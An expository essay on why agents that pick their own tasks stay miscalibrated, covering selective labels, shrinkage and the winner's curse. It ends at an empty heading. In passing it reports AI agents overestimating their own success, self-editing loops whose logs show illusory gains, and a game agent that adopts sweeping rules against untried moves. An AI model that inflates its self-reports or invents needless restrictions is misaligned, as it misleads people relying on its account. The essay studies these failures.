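# Overconfidence in agents that learn only from the tasks they choose

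## The problem of learning from tasks one has chosen

An agent is overconfident when it expects to succeed more often than it does. Experience should correct this, since a person or program that keeps failing at tasks it rated as easy should eventually rate them as harder. But an agent that picks its own tasks sees only the outcomes of the tasks it attempts. This can shield some of its overconfidence from correction, but not all of it, because the agent often attempts the tasks whose chances of success it overestimates, and sees itself fail.

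The problem appears in several fields under different names. In medicine it is called verification bias, which Begg and Greenes described in 1983. Doctors send only some patients for the definitive test, so estimates of a diagnostic method's accuracy are based on people whom somebody already had reason to test. In machine learning, Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised it in 2017 as the problem of selective labels, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). A judge deciding on bail, for instance, can learn whether a defendant would reoffend before trial only by releasing them. Learning theorists call a closely related problem "apple tasting", after the shopper who has to bite an apple to find out whether it is good.

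### The attempt loop

Stripped down, the situation is a loop.

1. A task arrives.
2. Before doing any work on it, the agent makes a forecast p, its probability of succeeding.
3. The agent compares p with a cut-off τ. If p is at least τ it attempts the task, and otherwise it declines.
4. After an attempt the agent sees the outcome y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. After declining it sees nothing.
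5. The agent may revise how it forecasts, and the next task arrives.

The tasks an agent takes on make up its attempted set, and the tasks it turns down make up its declined set. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, describe the same process for a lender, who scores every applicant, accepts those whose score reaches a threshold, and observes repayment only for the people accepted. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, set up the process for language models. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, each time asking how likely it was to succeed and whether it would accept. The model wrote the code and learned whether it had passed the tests only if it accepted. It could still see earlier contracts and results, so it had the chance to learn from them.

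This feedback is one-sided because the agent sees an outcome only when it accepts a task. Its record includes the tasks it accepted and failed, but it doesn't show when the agent declined a task it would have completed. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) gives the everyday example of someone who sorts good items from bad and throws away the ones they judge bad, so nobody can check those judgments later. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) marks each missing outcome in the learner's history with a star. It also lets the learner choose which case to look at next, as a company does when it reads a pile of applications and decides whom to interview. The agent in the loop above has less control because its tasks come from outside, but being able to decline them is enough to leave outcomes missing.

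This matters for AI agents that accept work, because they must decide whether to take a job by predicting their success before they start. An agent that overestimates its chances takes jobs it will fail, or doesn't hand them to a stronger model, and somebody pays for the attempt. Current agents do overestimate their chances. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to predict their own success on command-line tasks. Even GLM-5.2, among the strongest models with downloadable weights, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on the easier of two benchmarks.

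### Where the cut-off comes from

Suppose success pays +1, failure costs 1, and declining pays nothing, which are the stakes (in dollars) that Barkan and colleagues used. The expected gain from an attempt is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1,

and this is positive exactly when p is above 0.5. So the break-even cut-off is 0.5.

Other stakes move it. Let success pay R, let failure cost a penalty L, and let the attempt itself cost c whatever happens. The agent should attempt when pR − (1 − p)L − c is positive, that is, when

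p > (L + c) / (R + L).

*MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) reverses the same calculation for agents that bid for software jobs. The agent uses its forecast of success, p, to find the lowest price worth accepting, which is (c + L(1 − p)) / p. The paper's simulation sets the penalty, L, at $2. Ignoring the running cost, c, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time breaks even at 50 cents a job. If it believes its success rate is 90%, it will accept as little as 22 cents, and at that price it loses about 22 cents a job on average.

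The cut-off also depends on how the agent feels about risk. Barkan and colleagues write u(w) for the value an agent puts on having wealth w. At the cut-off it is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

τ u(w + 1) + (1 − τ) u(w − 1) = u(w).

If each dollar is worth as much as the last, τ is again 0.5. If losing a dollar hurts twice as much as gaining one helps, τ rises to 2/3. The language models tested behaved roughly like this, accepting above some threshold and declining below it, with thresholds that implied some aversion to risk. Step 3 of the loop is therefore a reasonable idealisation.

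None of this arithmetic protects an agent whose forecasts are wrong, because 2p − 1 is the real expected gain only if p is the real chance of success. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, make the point with an umbrella. If carrying one on a dry day costs 0.1 and getting caught without one costs 0.9, the best rule is to carry it whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. Someone who has only an imperfect forecast to go on should still use that rule, provided the forecast is calibrated. (The umbrella owner has one advantage over the contractor, which is finding out whether it rained either way.)

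### Calibration, overconfidence and discrimination

A forecaster is calibrated when forecasts agree with frequencies: of the tasks given 70%, about 70% succeed. In symbols,

E[y | p = v] = v for every forecast level v in use.

Calibration is a weaker property than it sounds. An agent that predicts its overall success rate for every task is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions don't help it choose among tasks. Gopalan and Hu point out that because calibration is an average over all cases given the same prediction, it can hold for a whole population and fail for a small group within it.

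Overconfidence is a cruder measure. Over a set S of n tasks it is the average forecast minus the success rate,

overconfidence(S) = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ), summing over the tasks in S,

when that difference is positive. A negative value means underconfidence. Barkan and colleagues use this measure, as do Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. A value of zero does not establish calibration, because errors can cancel. An agent that says 0.9 for half its tasks and 0.1 for the other half, when every one of them is really a coin flip, has zero overconfidence and terrible forecasts.

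Discrimination is about ranking: do the tasks that will succeed get higher forecasts than the tasks that will fail? The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve shows, as the cut-off moves, what share of the would-be successes the agent lets through against what share of the would-be failures. The area has a simpler reading. Draw one task that succeeds and one that fails, at random. Then

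AUROC = P(the success has the higher forecast) + ½ P(the two forecasts are equal).

AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. It depends only on the order of the forecasts, so it doesn't detect forecasts that are uniformly too high. Suppose an agent forecasts 0.95 for every task it will complete and 0.90 for every task it will fail. Its AUROC is 1, but if half the tasks fail, its overconfidence is 0.425. With a cut-off of 0.5 it would attempt every task, even though its forecasts perfectly separate the tasks it will complete from those it will fail. People often report how well forecasts rank outcomes (discrimination) but not whether their levels are accurate (calibration). *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) cites a review in which 63% of predictive models came with a discrimination figure and only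 36% with a calibration figure.

### Right about the attempted set, wrong about the declined set

Each of these quantities is defined over a set of tasks, and an agent that chooses its tasks can compute them only for its attempted set. For example, an agent with a cut-off of 0.5 might forecast a 0.8 chance of success on half its tasks and 0.3 on the other half. It attempts only the first half, and 80% of those succeed, so on its attempted set it is calibrated and its overconfidence is zero. If 60% of the tasks it declined would have succeeded, it is underconfident by 0.3 on those, and at stakes of +1 and −1 it gives up an expected 0.2 on each. But its record would be the same if the true rate were 30%, as it forecast. Calibration on the attempted set constrains E[y | p = v] only for v at or above the cut-off. For lower v, any success rate from 0 to 1 fits the data.

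Retraining on accepted cases can make matters worse. Valdrighi and colleagues construct an extreme example, which can be pictured as a lender with two types of applicant. Everyone would repay, and nine in ten applicants are of the second type. The lender's model has one adjustable number, θ, between 0 and some limit B. Any θ above 0 puts the forecast chance of repayment above one half for the first type and below it by the same amount for the second. So the lender accepts only the first type, sees every loan repaid, and refits the model to those loans, which raises θ to B. With B = 4, the forecasts become 98% for the accepted type, which is nearly right, and 2% for the rejected type, which is nearly as wrong as possible. If the lender had seen every applicant's outcome, the same procedure would have set θ to 0 and given everyone 50%. That is also a poor forecast, because the model is too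 simple to do well, but it does not reject nine-tenths of applicants without any evidence about them.

An outside observer can sometimes tell how an agent would have done on the tasks it declined. Barkan and colleagues drew their contracts from 271 tasks that every model in the original group had solved and 193 that every one had failed, so they knew how each declined contract would have gone. The models did not have this information, and an agent at work has no such pool of tasks with known results.

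### Three families of tasks

An example shows how these pieces interact. An agent receives equal numbers of tasks from three families, with stakes of +1 and −1. It starts with a cut-off of 0.5 and the forecasts below.

| Family | Forecast | True success rate | Decision | Gain expected per attempt | True gain per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.8 | 0.6 | attempt | +0.6 | +0.2 |
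| B | 0.7 | 0.4 | attempt | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.6 | decline | −0.4 | +0.2 |

The agent attempts A and B. Its average forecast across the two is 0.75 and its success rate is 0.5, so it starts out overconfident by 0.25. It expects to earn 0.5 per attempt but earns nothing, because its losses on B cancel its gains on A. An agent that knew the true success rates would attempt A and C instead.

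On the declined set, which is just family C, the agent is underconfident by 0.3. Over all three families, its average forecast is 0.6 and the true rate is about 0.53, so it is overconfident by roughly 0.07. The same agent is therefore badly overconfident, badly underconfident or nearly right on average, depending on which tasks one counts.

The agent's ranking ability changes too. AUROC is 0.60 on the attempted set, because the agent is more likely to succeed at A than at B. It is 0.50 over all three families, no better than chance, because the agent ranks C lowest when C should rank level with A. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) explains that a change in the mix of cases can affect discrimination and calibration differently because calibration depends on the outcomes of cases with given features, while discrimination depends on the features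 of cases with given outcomes.

The agent gets more evidence about some of the three errors than others. Each further attempt at A or B gives it evidence about that family, but no number of these attempts gives it evidence about C unless it has some reason to think the families are alike.

### What counts as doing the same thing again

How much an agent learns from an outcome depends on what it can connect the outcome to. The easiest case is when the same kind of task recurs and the agent recognises it. The agent can then keep a tally of outcomes for each kind of task, which is informative as long as the agent attempts that kind often enough.

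Often every task is new, as when a programmer never fixes the same bug twice. The agent can still group tasks by the forecast it gave them, count how many of its 70% tasks succeeded, and correct the 70% level to match. Failure on one task then lowers the forecast for quite different tasks that happened to get the same number. This pooling can hide real differences. Suppose two families of tasks both get a forecast of 0.75, but one has a true success rate of 0.6 and the other 0.4. If they show up in equal numbers, the agent sees a single level with a success rate of 0.5. An agent that then forecasts 0.5 for both is calibrated but cannot tell them apart. Gopalan and Hu note that one calibrated forecaster may give a 60% chance of rain and another 30% for the same day without contradicting each other, because each number is an average over a different collection of days. Pooling also doesn't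 help with levels below the cut-off, where the agent attempts no tasks and so gets no results.

The agent may also learn from a record shaped by other people's choices, as when a new loan officer inherits past loan files. Such a record can include outcomes for cases the newcomer would have declined, because earlier officers may have followed different rules. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) makes use of these differences between decision-makers. But the earlier officers may also have acted on information they never recorded. In the simulations in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022), calibration on the observed cases matched calibration in the full population when selection was random, or random after accounting for the recorded information. A perfectly calibrated model appeared to overstate the risk when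 selection favoured patients who turned out not to have the condition, and to understate it when selection favoured patients who did. Adjusting such a model to match the observed cases would make its forecasts less accurate for the full population.

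## Why chosen tasks turn out worse than forecast

An agent whose estimates are too low as often as too high can still be overconfident about the tasks it attempts. It turns down many of the tasks it underrates and takes on many of those it overrates, so overestimates are more common among the tasks it attempts. Some noise in the estimates is enough to cause this, even without wishful thinking.

The simplest case is choosing one option from several. Suppose a company compares three projects whose true value is zero. Its estimates are right on average, but each contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The company picks the project with the highest estimate. The highest of three such errors averages 0.85, so on average the company expects to gain 0.85 and gains nothing. Harrison and March described this kind of disappointment in 1984, and *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler,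 2006) gave it its current name.

The disappointment grows with the number of options, reaching about two standard deviations with thirty, according to *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*. It is smaller when the options really differ, because the option that looks best then tends to be the best. A simulation error led Smith and Winkler to understate the disappointment for options that differ. Their *Correction to* the paper (2007) raises it from 0.22 to 0.54 standard deviations when the three true values lie one standard deviation of noise apart. The company then picks the right project 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, it almost always picks the right one, and the disappointment falls to 0.07.

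None of this depends on the errors following a bell curve. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a two-step proof. Write μ for true values and V for estimates, let k be the option with the highest estimate, and let b be the option that is really best. Then

μₖ − Vₖ ≤ μₖ − V_b ≤ μ_b − V_b.

The first step holds because k has the highest estimate, and the second because b has the highest true value. The right-hand side averages zero because the estimates are unbiased and b is the same option whatever the errors are. So the surprise on the left averages zero or less, and less than zero if noise can ever lead to the wrong choice.

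### Clearing a cut-off

The agent in the attempt loop attempts every task whose estimated value V is above a cut-off c, which may be many tasks or none. Suppose the true value μ of arriving tasks is normally distributed with mean m and variance t². The agent's estimate is V = μ + error, where the error is independent of μ and has mean 0 and variance s².

Consider all the tasks that get the same estimate V. Their average true value is

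E[μ | V] = m + (t² / (s² + t²)) × (V − m).

A high estimate is partly a good task and partly a lucky error, and the fraction t²/(s² + t²) is the part that comes from real differences between tasks. Subtracting this average from V gives the overstatement at that estimate:

V − E[μ | V] = (s² / (s² + t²)) × (V − m).

Averaging over the chosen tasks then gives

mean overstatement = (s² / (s² + t²)) × (E[V | V > c] − m).

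For normal distributions, E[V | V > c] − m equals σφ(z)/(1 − Φ(z)), where σ = √(s² + t²), z = (c − m)/σ, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of a standard normal variable.

When m = 0, s = t = 1 and c = 0, the average estimate among chosen tasks is 1.13. Half of that is luck, so the tasks are worth 0.56 on average and the estimates overstate their value by the same amount. For declined tasks, the estimates are too low by an average of 0.56, and over all tasks they are right on average.

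When an agent is choosier, its chosen tasks are worth more on average, but it also overestimates them by more. If the cut-off rises to 1, the chosen tasks are worth 0.92 on average, but the agent expects 1.83. With the cut-off back at 0, halving the standard deviation of the noise in the agent's estimates reduces the overestimate to 0.18.

When most of the available tasks are not worth doing, the agent can lose on the tasks it chooses instead of just gaining less than it forecast. If the mean m is −1 and everything else is as before, the agent still attempts every task it estimates to be worth more than 0, which is about 24% of them. It expects to gain 0.83 per attempted task on average, but it loses 0.08.

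Forecasts of success can't go below 0 or above 1, so the normal model only approximates them, but selection still makes chosen tasks turn out worse than forecast on average. Suppose half of all tasks have a true success chance of 0.4 and half of 0.6, and the agent's forecast is equally likely to be 0.2 too low, exactly right, or 0.2 too high. The agent's forecasts are then as follows.

| Forecast | Share of tasks | Actual success rate | Decision at a cut-off of 0.5 |
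| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 1/6 | 0.4 | decline |
| 0.4 | 1/3 | 0.5 | decline |
| 0.6 | 1/3 | 0.5 | attempt |
| 0.8 | 1/6 | 0.6 | attempt |

Over all tasks, the average forecast and the success rate are both 0.5. On the tasks the agent attempts, the average forecast is 0.67 and the success rate is 0.53, so the agent is overconfident by 0.13.

Tasks with a 0.6 chance of success get an average forecast of 0.6, so these forecasts are unbiased. They are still miscalibrated, because tasks with a forecast of 0.6 succeed only half the time. The agent chooses tasks by their forecasts, so its chosen tasks can do worse than forecast unless the forecasts are calibrated.

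### Shrinking the estimates

The remedy is to replace each estimate V with E[μ | V], the average true value of tasks with that estimate. This pulls high estimates down towards the mean and low ones up, which statisticians call shrinkage. In the example with s = t = 1 and m = 0, it halves every estimate. The chosen tasks then have an average forecast of 0.56, which equals their average true value. In the table, it changes the forecast of 0.8 to 0.6 and that of 0.6 to 0.5.

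The reason this works is general. Let I be everything the agent knows about a task when it decides, and let its forecast be f = E[y | I], the correct expectation of the outcome y given that knowledge. If the decision depends only on I, then

E[y | chosen] = E[ E[y | I] | chosen ] = E[f | chosen].

The forecast already uses all the information that goes into choosing the task. The argument applies whether the agent takes the task with the highest forecast, takes every task above a cut-off, or follows any other rule based on I.

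*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out that shrinkage also leads to better choices. An option's correct expectation is what it will deliver on average, so choosing the option with the highest one does at least as well on average as any other method using the same information. Shrinkage can change which option ranks highest when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose true values have mean 0 and variance 1. An estimate of 3 with noise variance 9 shrinks to 0.3, while an estimate of 1 with noise variance 0.25 shrinks only to 0.8 and becomes the better choice.

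Shrinkage can move the cut-off even when every estimate is equally noisy. The shrunken estimate is positive only if the raw estimate V is above −m × s²/t². When the average task is worth −1 and s = t = 1, the agent should skip any task with a raw estimate below 1. It then attempts 8% of tasks instead of 24%, and gains an average of 0.32 per attempt instead of losing 0.08. Smith and Winkler call this kind of adjustment "disciplined skepticism".

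### When the agent shrinks by the wrong amount

To shrink correctly, the agent has to know how good its tasks are on average, how much they vary, and how noisy its own estimates are. Suppose it believes the mean is m′ and keeps a fraction λ′ of each estimate's distance from that mean, when the right numbers are m and λ = t²/(s² + t²). The overstatement that remains on the chosen tasks is

(1 − λ′)(m′ − m) + (λ′ − λ)(E[V | chosen] − m).

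The first term comes from a wrong idea of the average task. An agent that thinks tasks are better than they are shrinks its estimates towards a number that is too high. The second term comes from a wrong idea of the noise. In the running example, the right fraction to keep is a half. An agent that trusts its estimates too much and keeps three quarters is still too optimistic by 0.28 on the tasks it chooses, while one that keeps only a quarter is too pessimistic by the same amount.

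*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* argues that people usually trust their estimates too much. Someone who knows little about a class of tasks tends to assume a wide range of possible values, which makes a very high estimate look believable, so it hardly shrinks. With a flat enough prior, the Bayesian method is almost the same as taking the raw estimates at face value. *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020) notes the same problem in research, where too little shrinkage leaves overestimated effects that later fail to replicate. The overestimation grows when researchers look only at statistically significant results, since significance is also a cut-off. To address insufficient shrinkage, Smith and Winkler propose a hierarchical prior, which treats the average value as unknown and shrinks estimates towards a mixture of a prior guess and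 the average of the estimates actually made.

Another remedy, which needs no prior, is for the agent to make two independent, unbiased estimates of each option, choose with one, and use the other as its forecast for the chosen option. Because the errors in the two estimates are independent, the average disappointment is zero. The drawback is that neither the choice nor the forecast uses all the information. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, compared corrections like this one on simulated experiments in which a firm tests several treatments and deploys the winner. Cross-fitting, which uses different parts of the data for choosing and estimating, removed bias best when the treatments were similar. When they differed a lot, the uncorrected estimate did best. It was also good enough for picking the winner, which requires only the right ranking.

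The two estimates must have independent errors, though, and this is easy to get wrong. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, study decision rules built from historical records, such as which discount to offer a customer or which city to send a refugee to. An analyst fits a model that predicts the outcome of each possible decision, picks the decisions with the best predictions, and reports the gain that a model predicts for them. Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported such gains, 53 evaluated them this way. Many analysts train one model to choose and another, on separate data, to evaluate. This deals with random noise, but two models of the same kind can make the same systematic mistakes, for instance because both are too simple for the real relationship. The second model then overrates the same cases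 as the first, and more data will not fix this. Methods flexible enough to avoid this problem still pull their predictions towards zero where data are sparse, and Bastani and colleagues show that this bias can also inflate the gain predicted for the chosen decisions.

Researchers simulated refugee placement in a world where no assignment could beat a random one, to see how large an illusory gain could get. The standard method reported an increase in employment of about 60%. Published estimates for real refugees range from 22% to 75%. This does not mean that the real gains are zero, and one of the teams behind the published estimates later established gains with a method that does not rely on a model's predictions. Such methods use cases where the historical decision was made at random and happened to match the new rule's choice.

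A second opinion from a similar source has the same weakness. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) models panels of judges whose biases are partly shared. Averaging twelve judges whose biases correlate at 0.9 removes most of their random noise, but it removes bias only about as well as averaging 1.1 independent judges would. An agent that asks several copies of itself whether it will succeed should expect a steadier forecast that is still prone to its usual mistakes.

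### Why the next task disappoints too

Experience with one task does little to prevent disappointment on the next if every task is new. Suppose the agent from the running example completes fifty different jobs. After each one, it learns what the job was really worth and corrects its estimate for that job. The correction doesn't help with the next job, which has its own value and its own error. On average, the fiftieth job falls short of its estimate by 0.56, the same as the first.

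So the agent needs a correction for the whole class of tasks, which it can apply before it starts. The average shortfall in its own log of attempts is not enough, because the overstatement grows with the estimate. An estimate near 0 is hardly overstated, while an estimate of 3 is overstated by 1.5. If the agent deducts the average shortfall, 0.56, from every estimate, it will decline tasks with raw estimates between 0 and 0.56, which it should accept because their true values average more than zero. The tasks it still accepts have higher estimates, and their results still fall short of the corrected estimates by an average of 0.19. Shrinkage avoids both problems because it cuts high estimates by more.

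AI systems that edit themselves keep generating new options to choose from. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had small Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model saw its current instruction and some of its failures and wrote four new versions. The loop tested these on a small set of questions and kept the best one if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang also tested instructions on 600 questions not used for selection. When a loop used 16 questions for selection, its final score was 13 to 20 percentage points above its accuracy on the held-out questions. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

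Selection was more dangerous because most of the proposed edits were bad. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the version they were meant to replace. Hu and Tang consider a harmful edit that lowers performance by e, measured by a test whose noise has standard deviation e. The measurements of all such edits are right on average, but those that pass the test have a lucky error averaging 1.53e, so they appear to raise performance by about 0.53e on average. The loop's log therefore shows progress at every accepted edit, whether or not real performance has improved.

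Hu and Tang improved these forecasts with a class-wide correction. They estimated a shrinkage factor from how much the candidates in each round differed, and applied it to the winners' measured advantages over the other candidates. With 16 questions, this brought the average forecast within 0.6 points of the held-out result, compared with 5.0 points without shrinkage. But better forecasts did not lead to better final instructions. Over complete runs, none of the stricter acceptance rules they tried beat simply keeping whatever scored higher.

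One possible reason is that the loops reused the same questions in every round. An instruction that won partly by luck on those questions keeps its inflated score, and a later edit has to beat that score to replace it. With 16 questions, edits that replaced an earlier winner overstated their gains by 5.2 points, while the model for fresh questions predicted 9.7. This is consistent with the explanation, but the experiment did not isolate the cause. Testing the starting and current instructions separately on 64 unused questions removed the average bias from the reported gains, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

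### Winning an auction

A bidder in an auction can correctly use everything it knows and still overestimate the value of what it wins. The proof that shrinkage works assumes that the decision depends only on what the agent knows, but the winner of an auction also depends on the other bids. A bidder that wins learns that everyone else valued the prize less.

*The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) traces the winner's curse to a 1971 paper by Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield. When several companies bid for the right to drill in the same place, the oil is worth roughly the same to all of them, but each relies on its own experts' estimate of how much there is. The company with the most optimistic experts tends to bid the most and win. *On Competitive Bidding* quotes the engineers' conclusion that a company's estimates can be right on average over the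 tracts it bids on and still too high over the tracts it wins, and develops a model in which this holds much more generally.

Kagel and Levin (2001), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner’s Curse*, give a case where the necessary correction is easy to calculate. Each bidder gets an estimate x that is equally likely to fall anywhere within ε of the true value. Except near the ends of the range of possible values, a bidder who knows only its own estimate should expect the prize to be worth x. If x turns out to be the highest of n estimates, the expected value is

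x − ((n − 1)/(n + 1)) × ε.

With four bidders, the winner should subtract 60% of ε from its estimate, and with seven bidders, 75%. A company could check its estimates against every tract it had assessed, find them perfectly calibrated, and still overpay for the tracts it won. People find this correction hard to learn, even with feedback.

It is less clear how much money the oil companies lost this way. Thaler distinguishes between a winner who loses money and one who earns less than expected. He cites an analysis of 1,223 leases sold in the Gulf of Mexico between 1954 and 1969, in which 62% were dry and only 22% were profitable. In a second analysis of the same sales, which used a lower discount rate, the companies made money. Even so, 12 of the 18 main bidders would have done better with lower bids. Kagel and Levin warn that such data have other explanations. Companies may have allowed for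 the usual number of rivals and then overpaid when more turned up. They also had a motive to complain publicly about overbidding, since that could encourage their rivals to bid less.

A system that gives each job to the most confident AI agent is also running an auction. If a job is hard for every agent, the other agents' low forecasts are evidence of difficulty that the winner hasn't taken into account, but if the agents have unrelated strengths, those forecasts are only weak evidence about the winner's chances. Such a system can also pass over the agents that forecast most accurately. Arbuzov considers ten bidders, one of whom always knows the true value while the others make random errors. The bidder who knows the value wins only when all nine others guess too low, about once in five hundred auctions.

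Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*, describe a system designed to avoid rewarding unfounded confidence. It splits a question into steps and auctions each step among several models. Before comparing bids, it adjusts each model's stated confidence using past results on similar tasks, then subtracts a penalty for cost. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the system scored 71.9%, against 68.1% for the stronger of the two models working alone and 69.3% for the best rival way of dividing the work. Part of the improvement came from splitting up the questions. On scientific programming tasks, the system scored 44.4%, barely above the stronger model's 44.2%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this was because they had fitted the adjustment to competitive programming problems, which are a different class of task.

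Adjusting each model's confidence using past benchmark results also leaves out the effect of winning, because those results include tasks the model would have lost at auction. Agora can update its adjustments using the outcomes of its own auctions, which do reflect that effect, but only where there is a way to check the answers. Otherwise it relies on the benchmark results alone.

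## Which errors further attempts correct

An agent may attempt a kind of task because it overestimates its chances of success. If tasks of that kind recur, it will fail at them more often than it expected, and those failures will lower its estimate.

The three task families introduced earlier show which errors further attempts correct. The stakes are +1 and −1, and the cut-off is 0.5. Suppose the agent attempts a hundred tasks from family A and a hundred from family B, then replaces its forecast for each family with the success rate it observed. The table ignores luck, which would typically shift each rate by about 0.05.

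| Family | True success rate | First forecast | Forecast after the attempts | Decision from then on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | attempt |
| B | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | decline |
| C | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 (never tried) | decline |

On the tasks it attempts, the agent's overconfidence has fallen from 0.25 to zero. Over all three families, its average forecast has dropped from 0.6 to 0.43 while the true rate is still 0.53, so it has gone from slightly overconfident to underconfident by 0.1. It now earns 0.2 per attempt, up from zero, but gives up an expected 0.2 on every C task it declines.

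The same reasoning covers any forecast for a recurring kind of task. When the forecast is above the cut-off, the agent attempts the task and the results move the forecast towards the true rate. The agent doesn't attempt tasks with forecasts below the cut-off, so errors there persist. These errors harm the agent only if they are underestimates, because if the forecast is too high, the true rate is even further below the cut-off and the agent is right to decline.

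This is the best argument against the idea that experience with self-chosen tasks keeps an agent overconfident. It applies even if the agent never explores and knows nothing about selection effects, but it assumes that the task recurs with the same chance of success, and that the agent recognises the task, sees the true outcome and treats it as evidence about its own chances. Anyone who expects optimism to survive repeated attempts has to say which of these assumptions fails.

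An agent that revises its forecast after every attempt learns less about B than the table suggests. Suppose it treats its first forecast as a record of ten earlier attempts, so that 0.7 counts as seven successes and three failures. It then drops B as soon as its real failures outnumber its real successes by five, which takes 25 attempts on average. Because it stops attempting B at that point, its forecast stays just under 0.5 instead of falling to the true rate of 0.4. An early run of failures can also push the forecast for a good family below the cut-off. With the same weight on its first forecast, the agent drops A this way about 6% of the time.

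### The hot stove effect

People and organisations that repeat what has worked give up on options that look worse at first than they really are, and so never discover the mistake. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) calls this bias the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and afterwards wouldn't sit on a cold one either. The bias works against new and risky options, so a learner can seem cautious or set in its ways without disliking risk or change. Learning more slowly or remembering less reliably reduces the bias because a bad result then has less influence, but it also makes the learner stick for longer with options that really are bad.

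The review chapter *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023) gives the example of restaurants. People go back to restaurants they like and find out if their first impression was too generous, but they avoid those where they had a bad meal, so an unfairly bad impression lasts. The chapter uses the same asymmetry to explain some cases of mistrust.

In *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), a language-model agent did something similar in a game called GemForge. The agent ran on Opus 5, with written instructions that changed between rounds to reflect what had happened. It had tried one fusion, jade with opal, and got slag. By the fifth round, its instructions ruled out all second- and third-tier fusions, including combinations it had never tried. This is a single run, so it doesn't show how often agents overgeneralise like this.

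A learner doesn't have to abandon an option completely for the bias to appear. A company that has been disappointed by graduates of one university may still hire a few of them, just fewer than before. Denrell (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, works out what happens in such cases. A learner tries an option k times and gets an average payoff of x̄₁. If x̄₁ is above some level c, it tries the option h more times, and otherwise only l more times. It then takes the average of everything it has seen, x̄₂, as its estimate. If payoffs are normally distributed with a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ, the estimate averages

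E[x̄₂] = −[σ√k (h − l) / (√(2π) (k + l)(k + h))] × exp(−c²k / (2σ²)).

Suppose the learner starts with two trials, then takes ten more if their average is positive and one more if it is negative. With σ = 1, c = 0 and a true value of 0, the final estimate averages −0.141, and about 59% of estimates are too low.

This happens because later trials dilute good starts much more than bad ones. After a first average of +1, ten more trials bring the expected final average down to 2/12, or about 0.17. After a first average of −1, one more trial raises it only to −2/3. The two starts are equally likely, but their effects don't cancel.

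This holds well beyond normal distributions. Let n be the number of later trials and w = k/(k + n) the weight that the first trials carry in the final average. The later trials are right on average, so the whole bias comes from the first ones, and it equals

E[x̄₂] − μ = Cov(x̄₁, w),

where μ is the true mean. If a better start leads to more later trials, it also means a lower weight, and the covariance is negative. The bias is larger when payoffs vary more, which is why it hits risky options harder: with σ = 5, the estimate in the example averages −0.705. It fades as the total number of trials grows.

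The formula also applies to the reverse case, where a learner takes one more trial after a good start and ten more after a bad one. Its estimates then average +0.141. So an agent that keeps practising what went badly and leaves alone what went well will tend to overrate itself, even though it processes every result correctly.

People sometimes correct a false first impression. In *The road not taken* (2026), participants chose repeatedly between two identical options after early results made one look better. The researchers found no lasting preference when good choices earned money. But when good choices meant avoiding something unpleasant, participants showed signs of a lasting bias in both their choices and what they said about the options.

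### Learners that allow for small samples

A learner that takes averages at face value gives an average of three trials the same weight as an average of twelve. A Bayesian learner starts from a prior, which describes how true values vary across options, and departs from it only as far as the evidence justifies. Denrell shows that the beliefs of Bayesian learners are right on average, even if the learners take more trials after a good start.

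Let b₁ be the learner's belief after the first trials and b₂ its belief at the end. If the learner could predict that further trials would raise its belief on average, it should have raised that belief already. So E[b₂ | b₁] = b₁. Averaging over all learners gives E[b₂] = E[b₁] = m, where m is the average true value in the prior.

Yet most of these learners end up with beliefs below m. Suppose true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, so half of the options have negative values, and the learners know this. Each learner again takes two trials followed by ten or one. If single payoffs have a variance of 1 around the true value, 53.4% of learners finish with a negative belief, and this rises to 57.7% if the variance is 5.

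Negative beliefs tend to rest on three trials and stay close to the prior, while positive beliefs tend to rest on twelve and can move further from it. Many slightly low beliefs balance a smaller number of very high ones, so most agents are pessimistic although none has reasoned badly. Their beliefs are calibrated for the same reason that shrinkage works.

All of this depends on having the right prior. A wrong one can last, as the forecast of 0.3 for family C does.

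### Sampling, stopping and choosing

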